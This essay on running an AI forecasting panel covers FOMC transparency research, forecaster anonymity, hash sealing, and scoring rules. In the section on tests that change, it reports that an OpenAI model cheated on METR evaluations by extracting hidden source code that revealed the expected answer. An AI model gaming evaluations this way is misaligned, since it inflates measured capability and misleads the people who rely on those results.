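In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used an algorithm to sort what each Federal Reserve policymaker said into economic topics, and compared meetings before and after the 1993 decision to publish transcripts. They expected the strongest effects among less experienced members, who still had more of a reputation to build. Comparing them with experienced members also helps separate the effect of the transcripts from anything else that changed for everyone in 1993, such as the state of the economy.

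The promise of publication apparently made the newer members prepare more for meetings and take fewer risks in them. When policymakers described the economy, the newer members covered more topics and cited more figures. When the discussion turned to what to do about interest rates, they engaged less with the debate, kept to fewer topics and sounded more like Greenspan.

Hansen and colleagues also tried to measure which effect mattered more by checking whether other members later took up the topics that someone had raised. By this measure, the less experienced members became more influential after 1993, and the researchers concluded that better preparation probably helped more than conformity hurt. This is a reasonable measure of whether someone says something useful, but colleagues might also take up a topic because it is safe.

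Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, looked more directly at disagreement. They read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member voiced agreement with Greenspan's interest rate proposal. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement. Greenspan's standing also grew over these years, which may have made members more reluctant to contradict him. Because the study compares periods, this could bias its result more than it could bias the comparison between newer and older members.

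Together, these studies are the best reason to doubt that a two-year delay would remove the pressure to conform, since even a five-year delay didn't. But they compare delayed release with what members had believed was permanent secrecy. Nobody observed the same committee with immediate publication, which might have produced far more conformity, so organisers still don't know how much a two-year delay would help compared with naming forecasters immediately.

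Meetings should also produce more conformity than forecasting surveys. A policymaker who disagrees with the chair does so aloud, in front of someone who can make the job unpleasant, and the transcript may show them losing the argument. A forecaster types a number alone and doesn't need to persuade anyone. The gains in preparation may carry over to surveys better than the conformity does, because a forecaster who knows that readers will eventually see her forecast and rationale has a reason to check the current record on a benchmark before answering.

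### Forecasts that policymakers used to make a point

Once the Fed released its members' old forecasts by name, researchers could see whether a member's position on the committee affected their forecasts. The presidents of the regional Reserve Banks all attend the meetings and submit forecasts, but they take turns voting on interest rates. Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, used data Romer had compiled to compare the forecasts of presidents with and without a vote.

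FOMC members without a vote who wanted higher interest rates tended to forecast more inflation than the consensus, and those who wanted lower rates tended to forecast less. Tillmann interprets this as an attempt to influence a decision they couldn't vote on. In *Do FOMC members herd?*, Rülke and Tillmann (2011) similarly found that members scattered their inflation forecasts away from the consensus, more so if they had no vote. They found no such pattern for growth or unemployment.

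Nakazono's *Strategic behavior of Federal Open Market Committee board members* instead divides the committee into the governors in Washington, who always vote, and the Reserve Bank presidents. The governors stayed closer to the consensus, while the presidents moved away from it.

Some of this could be sincere rather than strategic, since someone who expects high inflation should also want higher interest rates. The difference between voters and non-voters is harder to explain that way, but the samples are small, with fewer than 20 people forecasting twice a year for less than a decade.

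These members were probably thinking about their colleagues rather than about readers ten years later. Delayed naming did not stop them from exaggerating, but it allowed researchers to discover that they had. On an AI panel, someone who wants stricter regulation might similarly overstate the chance of dangerous capabilities, and someone who opposes it might understate that chance. Readers would need the names to look for this.

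### Experiments on accountability

Experiments in psychology can show whether accountability changes people's judgement, because the researcher decides who has to answer to whom. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews these experiments. When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to move towards its view. They think more carefully and self-critically if they learn beforehand that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know.

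A forecaster often knows her manager's views, but she can't know what people will think when they read her forecast in two years. This supports delaying the release of names and telling forecasters about it before they answer. If she learns of the release afterwards, she can only defend a number she has already given.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly divided more than a thousand participants in a ten-month forecasting tournament into four groups. The organisers held one group accountable for accuracy, one for how well they reasoned, and one for both, and kept the fourth as a control.

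The accountable forecasters did better than the control group. Those judged on accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over the ten months. But judging people on their reasoning made them better at sharing knowledge, which helped others who read their explanations. Judging people on both made them more accurate than judging reasoning alone, and better at sharing knowledge than judging accuracy alone.

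This is encouraging for a scheme that scores forecasts and publishes rationales, and it is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between surveys. But these participants were accountable to tournament organisers, and a bad score wouldn't have harmed their careers. The experiment shows that people forecast better when someone checks their work, which an organiser could do without publishing names.

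*Reputational Herding in Financial Markets* (Roider and Voskort, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment on career worries. Some participants traded in an artificial market, and others acted as employers who set the traders' wages after watching what they did. In this kind of experiment, researchers know what information each trader had, so they can distinguish copying from honest agreement, which is difficult with real surveys. But a laboratory wage is at stake only for an afternoon, and someone willing to risk it might still hesitate to contradict her employer in print.

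### What people at AI companies won't say in public

Some direct evidence indicates that AI company employees avoid putting their names to their views. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns about risks, and asked companies to allow more open criticism. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

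The letter shows that some employees would state a view only if their names were kept from the public, and that this was more common among people whose employer could still punish them. But people who sign open letters are unusual, and this letter concerned warnings and criticism, so it doesn't show that the signers would have misstated a forecast about a benchmark.

Former employees also had reasons for caution. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, refused to sign and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce them.

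Unlike the embarrassment in most economic models, this kind of penalty doesn't necessarily fade with time. If a contract forbids someone from saying that the company's next model will disappoint, publishing the forecast two years later may still break it. An organiser would need to ask about contracts before recruiting, and might find that some people can safely forecast only other companies' products.

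The pressure isn't always so severe. Ajeya Cotra, for example, met only mild criticism of her forecast for automated AI research. But people who already forecast under their own names probably mind exposure least. Comparing their forecasts with those of anonymous laboratory staff wouldn't isolate the effect of naming, because the two groups also differ in personality, employer and information.

The results from economics are therefore a better guide to what can go wrong than to how much. Economic forecasters typically give a single number for a familiar quantity four times a year, and may sell the same number to clients. AI forecasters often give probabilities for events without close precedent. They may also work for or own shares in the company whose progress they are forecasting, which could give them reason to be optimistic as well as to conform.

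An organiser could measure the effect of naming by randomly assigning naming rules within a panel, but a panel of 40 would be too small to detect a modest effect on a single question. Suppose that people's probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 20 people named immediately and 20 named later, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups' averages only if the true difference were about 22 points. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, it would need almost 400 people in each group.

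Asking many questions would help, but less than it seems, because the same person's answers tend to be correlated. The organiser should compare both the groups' average forecasts and how far each group's forecasts are from the consensus. If naming makes half the forecasters more cautious and the other half bolder, the average might not change even if both effects are large.

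## Collecting and publishing forecasts without revealing who made them

Withholding names makes forecasters more candid only if they trust the organiser to keep the names secret. An organiser can expose names at any stage, from the first invitation to the published spreadsheet, and some of these leaks are easy to miss.

### Recruiting company insiders

Employees of AI companies are useful forecasters, but they are easy to identify and, as LEAP found, hard to recruit. Those who join may also skip questions. Murphy and colleagues report that several panellists do so because they have inside information. These panellists finish quickly, so the institute excludes people as careless only if they both average under 15 minutes per survey and write fewer than ten words per rationale.

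A forecast can breach a confidentiality agreement even if nobody makes money from it. Suppose an engineer has seen an unreleased model score 80% on a benchmark where the public record is 50%. If she gives a 99% chance that some model will pass 75% by December, she has largely revealed the result. Giving a 60% chance instead would protect the secret but misstate her belief, so skipping the question is better than giving either answer.

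Insider trading rules apply when someone profits from confidential information or helps another person to profit. Under US securities law, an employee who passes on important non-public information for a personal benefit can be liable if the recipient trades on it. *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes similar cases that US authorities are now bringing over prediction markets, where people bet on events. In May 2026 they charged a Google software engineer who had allegedly used internal data about the company's "Year in Search" rankings to make about $1.2 million. He traded as "AlphaRaccoon", but investigators allege that they traced the account's cryptocurrency wallets to him.

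Answering a survey isn't a trade, so these charges don't show that joining a forecasting panel is illegal. Prizes for accuracy make this less clear. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The company's policies forbid using such information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets", and a $500 prize for predicting OpenAI's next benchmark score seems to count as personal gain too.

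An organiser could ask employers to let their staff take part, but that would tell the employers who is on the panel. It is simpler to bar employees from questions about their own company and pay them a flat fee. They may still have confidential information that bears on general benchmark questions, so they also need to be able to skip those.

Skipped questions can reveal information too. If forecaster 17 answers everything except the questions about OpenAI, readers will guess where she works. If she answers OpenAI questions for months and then skips one about its next release, readers may guess that the release is close.

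If forecasters skip questions about their own employer, the gaps can reveal where they work. To prevent this, the organiser could have everyone skip one company's questions. Suppose a panel of 40 gets four questions about each of four companies and four general ones. Employees would skip their own employer, and the organiser would assign the other forecasters at random so that ten people skip each company. Readers who saw that forecaster 17 had skipped the OpenAI questions could not tell from that alone whether forecaster 17 worked there. The panel would make 640 forecasts instead of 800. If forecasters keep the same codes from round to round, they would also have to keep skipping the same company. Otherwise, readers could identify the employees because the company they skip would never change.

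### Asking for consent to later naming

Organisers often reuse a standard confidentiality form, which may rule out naming forecasters later. The Social Science Prediction Platform tells participants that publications of its results will not use individual names. The RAND Forecasting Initiative says that researchers who reanalyse its data won't connect it to specific users, and that it will ask separately before quoting anyone directly. These promises are reasonable for those projects, but an organiser who had made them would need new consent before releasing names.

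Forecasters need to know what the organiser will publish at first and what it will add later, including whether their rationales and employers will appear beside their names. The form should give the release date or the rule that determines it, say who holds the list of names, and explain what happens if the list leaks. It shouldn't guarantee anonymity until the names are released, even if that would reassure forecasters, because a leak could happen before then. RAND's form warns that "breaches are always possible".

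Withdrawal is harder to handle. RAND lets people leave at any time and ask it to delete their data. On a panel with delayed naming, forecasters who had done badly could do this just before the names were published, and readers would see mostly good records. The organiser could instead let people stop forecasting at any time but have them agree at the start to be named on any forecasts they made before leaving. European data protection law generally lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data, so a panel with European members would need legal advice on whether such an agreement would hold.

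### Collecting the forecasts

Small corrections to forecasts can matter a lot in an individual record even when they don't matter in a group median. Murphy and colleagues changed impossible values to the nearest possible ones, removed answers whose percentiles were in the wrong order, and raised any FrontierMath forecast below the existing record of 19%. These checks affected less than 1% of forecasts, but if the institute had published individual records, some panellists would have found numbers under their names that they never entered.

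It is better to reject impossible answers while the forecaster can still fix them. LEAP's survey software is designed to do this, but people can sometimes edit a forecast after it has passed the check. An organiser who has to correct an answer later should publish both the original and the corrected version.

### Sealing what the organiser holds back

If an organiser publishes a forecast immediately, readers can already see that it came before the outcome. Sealing is useful for material the organiser publishes later, such as exact numbers, original rationales and the list of names, because it lets readers check that nobody changed it in the meantime.

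The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common version, the string always has 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string. Sealing a forecast takes five steps:

1. The organiser writes the forecast in a fixed format, such as "wave 3, question 12, forecaster 17, 35%".
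2. The organiser adds a long random string to the text and keeps it secret.
3. The organiser calculates the hash of the whole text.
4. The organiser publishes the hash by the deadline, and several outsiders keep dated copies.
5. When the time comes to reveal the forecast, the organiser publishes the text and the random string. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

Without the random string, anyone who knew the format could uncover a sealed forecast by hashing all 101 possible whole-number percentages and seeing which one matched, which would take a fraction of a second. A random string of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. Each forecast needs its own string, because opening a forecast reveals its string and would make any other forecast sealed with the same string easy to guess.

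The list of names needs the same protection. Once the organiser has sealed "forecaster 17 is Jane Smith", it can't later credit a friend with forecaster 17's excellent record. If the panel's 40 members are publicly known, the seal also needs a random string, because without one an outsider could find the name in at most 40 guesses.

Even a perfect seal doesn't stop people from hiding bad forecasts. Someone could seal 32 sets of answers to five yes/no questions, one for every possible combination of outcomes, and a year later open only the set that was entirely right. To prevent this, the organiser has to publish a count at the deadline, for example 40 forecasters, 20 questions and 800 sealed entries, with skipped questions sealed as blanks. It must later open all 800, or list the ones it can't open.

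If only the forecasters keep the random strings, the organiser can't read a forecast early, but a forecaster who did badly can claim to have lost the string. If the organiser keeps a copy of each string, it can open every forecast on time, but forecasters have to trust it not to read them early or leak them.

A hash can't show that forecaster 17 is a real person, or that she isn't also forecaster 23. A trusted custodian can check both, and can contact her if there is a problem. But without a hash, readers have to trust the custodian that nobody altered the records. An organiser can combine the two fairly easily, with the custodian holding the names and readers using the hashes to check that the records haven't changed.

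### How outsiders identify a forecaster

Suppose a member of the 40-person panel says on a podcast that she gives a 35% chance to some event. The published file has only one row with 35% for that question, and it belongs to forecaster 17. Because the file gives each forecaster a persistent identifier, listeners can now find her other 19 answers too, which she did not choose to reveal. These might include a 5% chance that her employer will release its next model on time.

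An extreme forecast can identify someone even when nothing links their answers. In the Federal Reserve's projections of September 2025, one anonymous dot put the appropriate interest rate at the end of the year at 2.875%, three-quarters of a percentage point below any other. Stephen Miran, a White House adviser who had joined the Fed just before the meeting, cast the only vote for a half-point cut. Reuters' *Miran's Fed dissent makes a splash, fails to sway the outcome* (2025) reported that analysts had no doubt the dot was his. MNI's *FED: Gov Miran: Rates Quite Far From Neutral* reported that he confirmed this on CNBC two days after the Fed published the dots.

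Once people have identified one of a person's forecasts, they start looking for the others. *One of These Is Not Like the Others*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, also linked Miran to the highest growth projections for 2026 and 2027, which were close to the administration's forecast. That link is plausible but much less certain than the match with his interest-rate dot, and the Fed won't release the names until about 2030.

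Outsiders can also identify the wrong person. If the podcast guest has changed her mind since the survey, the 35% could be a colleague's. She can deny that the row is hers, but every denial reduces the number of people it could belong to.

### What the remedies cost

An organiser can make forecasters harder to identify by publishing less detail or publishing it later. Most of these measures have little downside once the forecasters are named, but some make it harder for outsiders to check scores before then.

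| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs when scoring forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding probabilities to the nearest ten points | More people share each number | Usually very little, but 1% and 4% both become 0% |
| New identifiers for each wave | Someone who recognises a forecaster in one wave can't find her in the others | Outsiders can't combine her waves until the names come out |
| Broad group labels | More people share each label | Individual scores stay the same, but outsiders can't compare narrow groups |
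| Delayed rows | Outsiders see only group figures at first | Outsiders can't check any individual score until the rows come out |
| Paraphrased rationales | The forecaster's wording and personal details disappear | Numerical scores stay the same, but outsiders can't judge the original reasoning |

Rounding barely affects scores on most questions. If the podcast guest's 35% is well calibrated, rounding it to 40% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.05² = 0.0025. Rounding matters more for rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 4% is important.

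Rounding gives limited protection to someone who often talks about her forecasts. If answers were independent and spread evenly over the 11 rounded values, an average of about 3.5 of the other 39 panellists would match her on any one question, and only 0.3 would match her on two. Real answers cluster, so rounding protects people with common views more than these figures suggest, and people with unusual views less. The Fed rounds the interest-rate forecasts in its dot plot, but people could still identify Miran's.

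The organiser can publish rounded forecasts without losing precision permanently if it seals the exact numbers and opens them when it releases the names. Until then, it shouldn't publish exact scores for single questions, because readers can use them to recover the exact forecasts. If the event happens and forecaster 17's Brier score is 0.4225, anyone can work out that she said 35%.

On a small panel, labels that describe forecasters can help identify them. A 40-person panel with LEAP's mix of experts would have about three people (8%) from top AI laboratories and about nine under the label "AI industry". Even a group of nine may not keep individual forecasts private if its members agree. If all nine give a probability of 90% or more, a manager who knows that an employee is on the panel learns roughly what the employee forecast without having to find her row.

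Giving each forecaster a new code in every wave limits how many answers one careless remark can expose. After ten waves of 20 questions, a remark that reveals who gave one answer could expose that forecaster's other 199 if her code is permanent, but only 19 if it changes each wave. New codes don't help much if she repeats the same unusual forecast in every wave, because readers could use it to link them.

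Delaying publication of the individual rows best protects a forecaster with extreme views, because outsiders have no rows to match to a name. If the organiser has sealed the rows, readers can later check that nobody changed them while they were secret.

### Rationales in the age of AI search

Written explanations are probably more likely than numbers to reveal a forecaster, because AI models can now search the web for the person who wrote them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave AI agents profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agents correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. These users had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people trying to hide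 their identity.

The same researchers also tested their agent on interviews in which scientists had described their use of AI. Anthropic had published these interviews after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists, though nobody could confirm this with certainty. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) had earlier matched six of 24 such interviews to specific publications. In several cases, follow-up questions had drawn out details that identified the person only in combination.

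Forecasters' rationales can build up in the same way. At LEAP's average of 92 words, an expert who explains 60 forecasts a year writes about 5,500 words, several times as much as a typical interview. Most of this will be about AI rather than the forecaster's own work, which should make it less revealing. But a phrase like "when we tested this last spring" could be enough to identify the forecaster, especially if the organiser has published a list of the 40 people who might have written it.

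Deleting names from the text isn't enough to hide who wrote it. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) masked the names of people, organisations and so on in a sample of synthetic interviews that AI models had identified. At least one model could still identify 85.3% of the interviews.

Rewriting works better but loses information. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested several methods on 53 real interviews that an AI agent had previously identified:

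| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that removes names and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by an AI model, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite by an AI model, with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated masking and rewriting aimed at each interview's identifying details | 0–7 | 72–76% |

The ranges in the middle column mostly reflect differences between the three AI models that tried to identify people. A newer model might do better than any of them, and it could be used on paraphrases published today, since those will still be online.

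An organiser could publish short paraphrases of forecasters' reasons under codes, and release the originals later with the names. It should let forecasters check the paraphrases first, because a paraphrase can easily make a cautious argument sound confident. It could instead publish one summary of everyone's reasons for each question, which would hide identities better but wouldn't show whose reasoning was good.

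Li and colleagues recommend testing a release against several AI models before publishing it. This carries an unusual risk for a panel forecasting AI, because sending unpublished rationales to a commercial model could mean sending them to a forecaster's employer. An organiser can avoid this by running open-weight models on its own computers. In the study, open-weight models rewrote the interviews about as well as the commercial model did.

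### Publishing the file

An anonymised spreadsheet can still reveal who made each forecast. If the rows are sorted by surname or by when people joined, a reader with a list of members can match many of the rows to names. The organiser should shuffle the rows, export only the columns it means to publish, and give the date of each forecast but not the time.

A published membership list makes the panel more credible but can help readers identify people who join or leave. If one name disappears from the list in September and forecaster 17's answers stop the same month, readers could guess that they are the same person. The Philadelphia Fed describes the people on its list only as "recent" contributors, which makes this matching less reliable. An AI panel could publish one list a year or give forecasters new codes in each wave.

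### The custodian's duties

The custodian has to keep the list secret until the release date and make sure it still exists then. The custodian should store the list separately from the website that collects forecasts, limit and record access to it, and keep an encrypted copy somewhere else. Someone also needs authority to release the names if the organiser closes or loses interest.

Records other than the list may also show who took part. The RAND Forecasting Initiative pays awards through a contractor, which uses payment services that collect names and bank details. RAND says it doesn't receive the deposit information, but paying panelists separately for each wave would still leave a record of who had answered and when. A custodian should know about every record of who took part, including old emails and backups.

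The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, uses the website OpenReview for peer review. In November 2025, according to ICLR, a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and the people overseeing them. OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour after the conference learned of it, but people had already copied details for more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the total. One person posted reviewers' identities on 600 papers, and outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. Someone might have known about the bug for more than two weeks, according to reports.

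The conference could partly repair the damage by assigning new people to oversee the papers and restoring an earlier version of the reviews. If a forecasting panel's members were identified, it could tell them immediately, issue new codes and let people leave, but the forecasts it had already published would no longer be anonymous.

A court can also order a custodian to hand over the list. An AI company might want it to sue an employee who broke a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator might want it to investigate suspicious trades. If a government agency or public university holds the list, journalists may be able to request it under freedom of information laws.

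A court order can override a promise of confidentiality. Boston College researchers told former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that their recorded interviews would stay confidential until they died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the recordings on behalf of the British authorities, and after a long court fight the college had to hand over several.

A custodian shouldn't promise to keep the names secret whatever happens, because the law may require it to disclose them. It can promise to challenge demands that are too broad, to hand over no more than the law requires, and to warn forecasters first if the law allows it. It can also avoid keeping employment records and draft forecasts, since a court can't make it hand over records it doesn't have.

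## Resolving the questions and scoring each forecaster

Someone has to decide what happened before an organiser can score the forecasters. This is often hard for AI forecasts because the people who run capability tests keep correcting and replacing those tests.

### Tests that change after people forecast

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

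Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance that the model's time horizon would be above 24 hours. Her Brier score on this question is 0.64 if the organiser uses the estimate of 11.3 hours, and 0.04 if it uses 71 or 270 hours. Over 20 questions, the choice of estimate changes her average score by 0.03.

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 40 hours for the standard figure, and 13 to 11,400 hours if METR discards the cheating attempts. An organiser can still resolve the question using METR's standard figure, but the forecasters who score higher haven't necessarily understood the model better.

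METR also revises results it has already published. In March 2026 it fixed a mistake in fitting the curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of a task. METR (2026) reported that the fix cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower a time horizon of 15 hours to 12, so the answer to a question with a 13-hour threshold would change from yes to no.

The mistake had made the fitted curves slightly too flat. In METR's model, the two time horizons it reports are related as follows:

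80% time horizon = 50% time horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β is the steepness of the curve, so the two numbers are further apart when the curve is flatter. To show how odd the consequences can be, METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% time horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A forecaster could therefore lose points for correctly predicting that a model would stop failing easy tasks.

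The choice of tasks matters even more than the curve. Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes on all of METR's tasks, but 7 hours and 11 minutes on those METR had kept private. METR suspects the gap reflects a handful of tasks the model happened to be good at. METR has few long tasks, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

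METR presented results from a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. METR therefore changed the measure six weeks before the deadline for January forecasts of its end-of-year record. Scoring those forecasts on the old tasks wouldn't help much, because METR considers them unreliable above 16 hours.

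Cotra (2026) anticipated this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She thought her colleagues at METR might struggle to make similar new tasks that were hard enough to last the year. She guessed that AI agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. She might be right about the models without an official measurement to confirm it.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the mathematics benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcement, adds that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed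 broadly similar. The correction would therefore have been much less likely to change the answer to a question about which company leads than to a question about whether any model exceeds 50%.

The AI Digest forecasters' median for FrontierMath in 2025 was near-perfect, but it matched the score on the uncorrected version of the test. They should keep the credit, because they forecast the score that Epoch AI would report. But that score depended partly on how many correct answers the faulty test marked as wrong, which presumably nobody was trying to predict.

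They also had a misleading starting point, because the survey gave OpenAI's own figure for its o3 model, about 25%, as the current record but used Epoch AI's tests to determine the outcome. o3's best score in those tests was 18.7%. Another benchmark in the survey, OSWorld, changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of its tasks use live data from the web, as Epoch AI later noted. The test that resolved the OSWorld question was therefore substantially different from the one people were forecasting at the start of the year.

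### What to fix in advance

Most of these problems are manageable if the organiser decides how to handle them before anyone forecasts. For a question about whether any model will reach a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours by the end of 2026, the criteria might look like this:

| Decision | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Source | METR's time-horizon page, or another METR report if the page gives no figure for the model |
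| Which number | The point estimate, even if the confidence interval includes 24 hours |
| Cheating | METR's standard treatment |
| Task set | The one in use when the question opened, unless METR has stopped using it |
| Dates | The model is public by 31 December, and METR reports the result by 31 January |
| Corrections | Those METR publishes by 28 February count, and later ones don't |
| No usable number | A fallback source, named in advance |
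| Who decides | Two named people who don't forecast on the panel |

The gap between the two dates matters because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and often longer. If the model and its result both had to appear by 31 December, the question would effectively exclude models released after early December.

METR might also publish no number for the most capable model. It warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record. After the update of 8 May 2026, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without time horizons. A company can also affect what METR publishes. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says the agreement didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on private information.

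Cancelling a question when METR doesn't publish the number needed to resolve it can favour forecasters who expected slow progress. If AI progresses slowly, METR's tasks can still measure the models and everyone receives a score. If it progresses very fast, the tasks become too easy, METR stops giving precise figures, and the organiser cancels the question just when the forecasters who expected fast progress would have won. Resolving the question as "no" would be worse, since those forecasters would lose points for being right. As a fallback, the question could resolve "yes" if METR states that a model is beyond the range it can measure and that range extends past 24 hours.

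The organiser should also publish how the scores would change if any resolution that a reasonable person might dispute had gone the other way. If one forecaster said 80% and another said 20%, switching the answer to that question moves the gap between their 20-question averages by 0.06, which could easily reverse their order.

### Scoring a probability

For n yes/no questions, the average Brier score is:

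Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. To see why the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. Her expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. The first term depends only on how uncertain she is, so her report can't change it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if p = q. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, she expects a score of 0.21. If she reports 90% instead, she expects 0.25.

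Some sensible-looking rules don't have this property. Suppose the organiser scored people by the distance between p and o, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. She would do best to round all her forecasts to 0% or 100%.

Few readers know whether a Brier score of 0.17 is good. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* proposes the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Someone who always answers 50% gets 50%, and someone with perfect foresight gets 100%. An organiser who uses it should average the Brier scores across questions before converting to the index. For a single question, the square root of the Brier score is the absolute difference between p and o, so averaging the converted scores would bring back the incentive to claim certainty.

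Readers also need to know which version of the Brier score they are seeing. The formula Himmelstein (2021) gives in a talk on measuring accuracy adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes. On a yes/no question, this counts the errors for both "yes" and "no", so every score is twice as large as when only "yes" is counted, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5 instead of 0.25.

### Scoring a range

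Many AI questions ask for a quantity, such as a time horizon or a benchmark score, and forecasters answer with percentiles. Quantile loss scores each percentile separately. If x is the value the forecaster gave for the percentile τ (0.25 for the 25th, for example) and y is the outcome, the loss is:

τ × (y − x) if the outcome is above x

(1 − τ) × (x − y) if the outcome is below x

Suppose two people forecast a time horizon, and the outcome is 6 hours:

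| Percentile | First forecast | Loss | Second forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 2 hours | 0.25 × 4 = 1.00 | 3 hours | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |
| 50th | 3 hours | 0.50 × 3 = 1.50 | 5 hours | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 |
| 75th | 5 hours | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 9 hours | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |
| Total | | 3.25 | | 2.00 |

The second forecast does better because its median is closer and its range includes the outcome. But a forecaster can't win by giving a very wide range. A forecast with percentiles of 1, 5 and 30 hours has the same median as the second forecast, and its range also includes the outcome, but its loss is 7.75.

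Quantile loss is proper for a similar reason to the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster raises her 75th percentile slightly. Each extra hour adds 0.25 to her loss if the outcome is below her number and subtracts 0.75 if it is above. The expected increase and decrease balance when she thinks there is a 75% chance that the outcome will be below her number, which is what a 75th percentile means.

For time horizons, measuring the loss in hours gives too much weight to fast progress. Cotra's 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles for the end of 2026 were about 15, 24 and 40 hours. If the outcome is 12 hours, half her median, her loss is 14. If it is 48 hours, twice her median, her loss is 25. At 270 hours her loss would be 358, which would outweigh her results on every other question. Taking logarithms first measures the loss in doublings, and the three losses become about 1.1, 1.0 and 4.8. The rule remains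 proper because a forecaster's median is still her median after taking logarithms.

Ranges also show whether people are too sure of themselves. The AI Digest survey let people add an 80% interval to each forecast, and about a third gave a valid one. The interval contained the outcome for 87% of these people on SWE-bench Verified but only 58% on the revenue of AI companies. Across all seven questions, the figure was about 77%, close to the ideal 80%. This is decent evidence about the group, but we can learn little about any one forecaster from seven questions. Someone whose intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time would still miss at least one of the seven about four times in five.

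### Hard questions, skipped questions and late answers

A forecaster who answers easy questions gets a better Brier score than an equally good forecaster who answers hard ones. Suppose forecaster 17 averages 0.08 on ten questions where the rest of the panel averages 0.10, and forecaster 23 averages 0.22 on ten different questions where the rest average 0.28. Forecaster 17 has the better raw score, but forecaster 23 beat the rest of the panel by more, 0.06 compared with 0.02.

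Subtracting the panel's average score on each question fixes most of this. It can still go wrong if only the best forecasters attempt the hardest questions, because each of them then looks merely average. A better method is to estimate a difficulty for every question and a skill for every forecaster at the same time, using all the answers:

score = difficulty of the question − skill of the forecaster + luck

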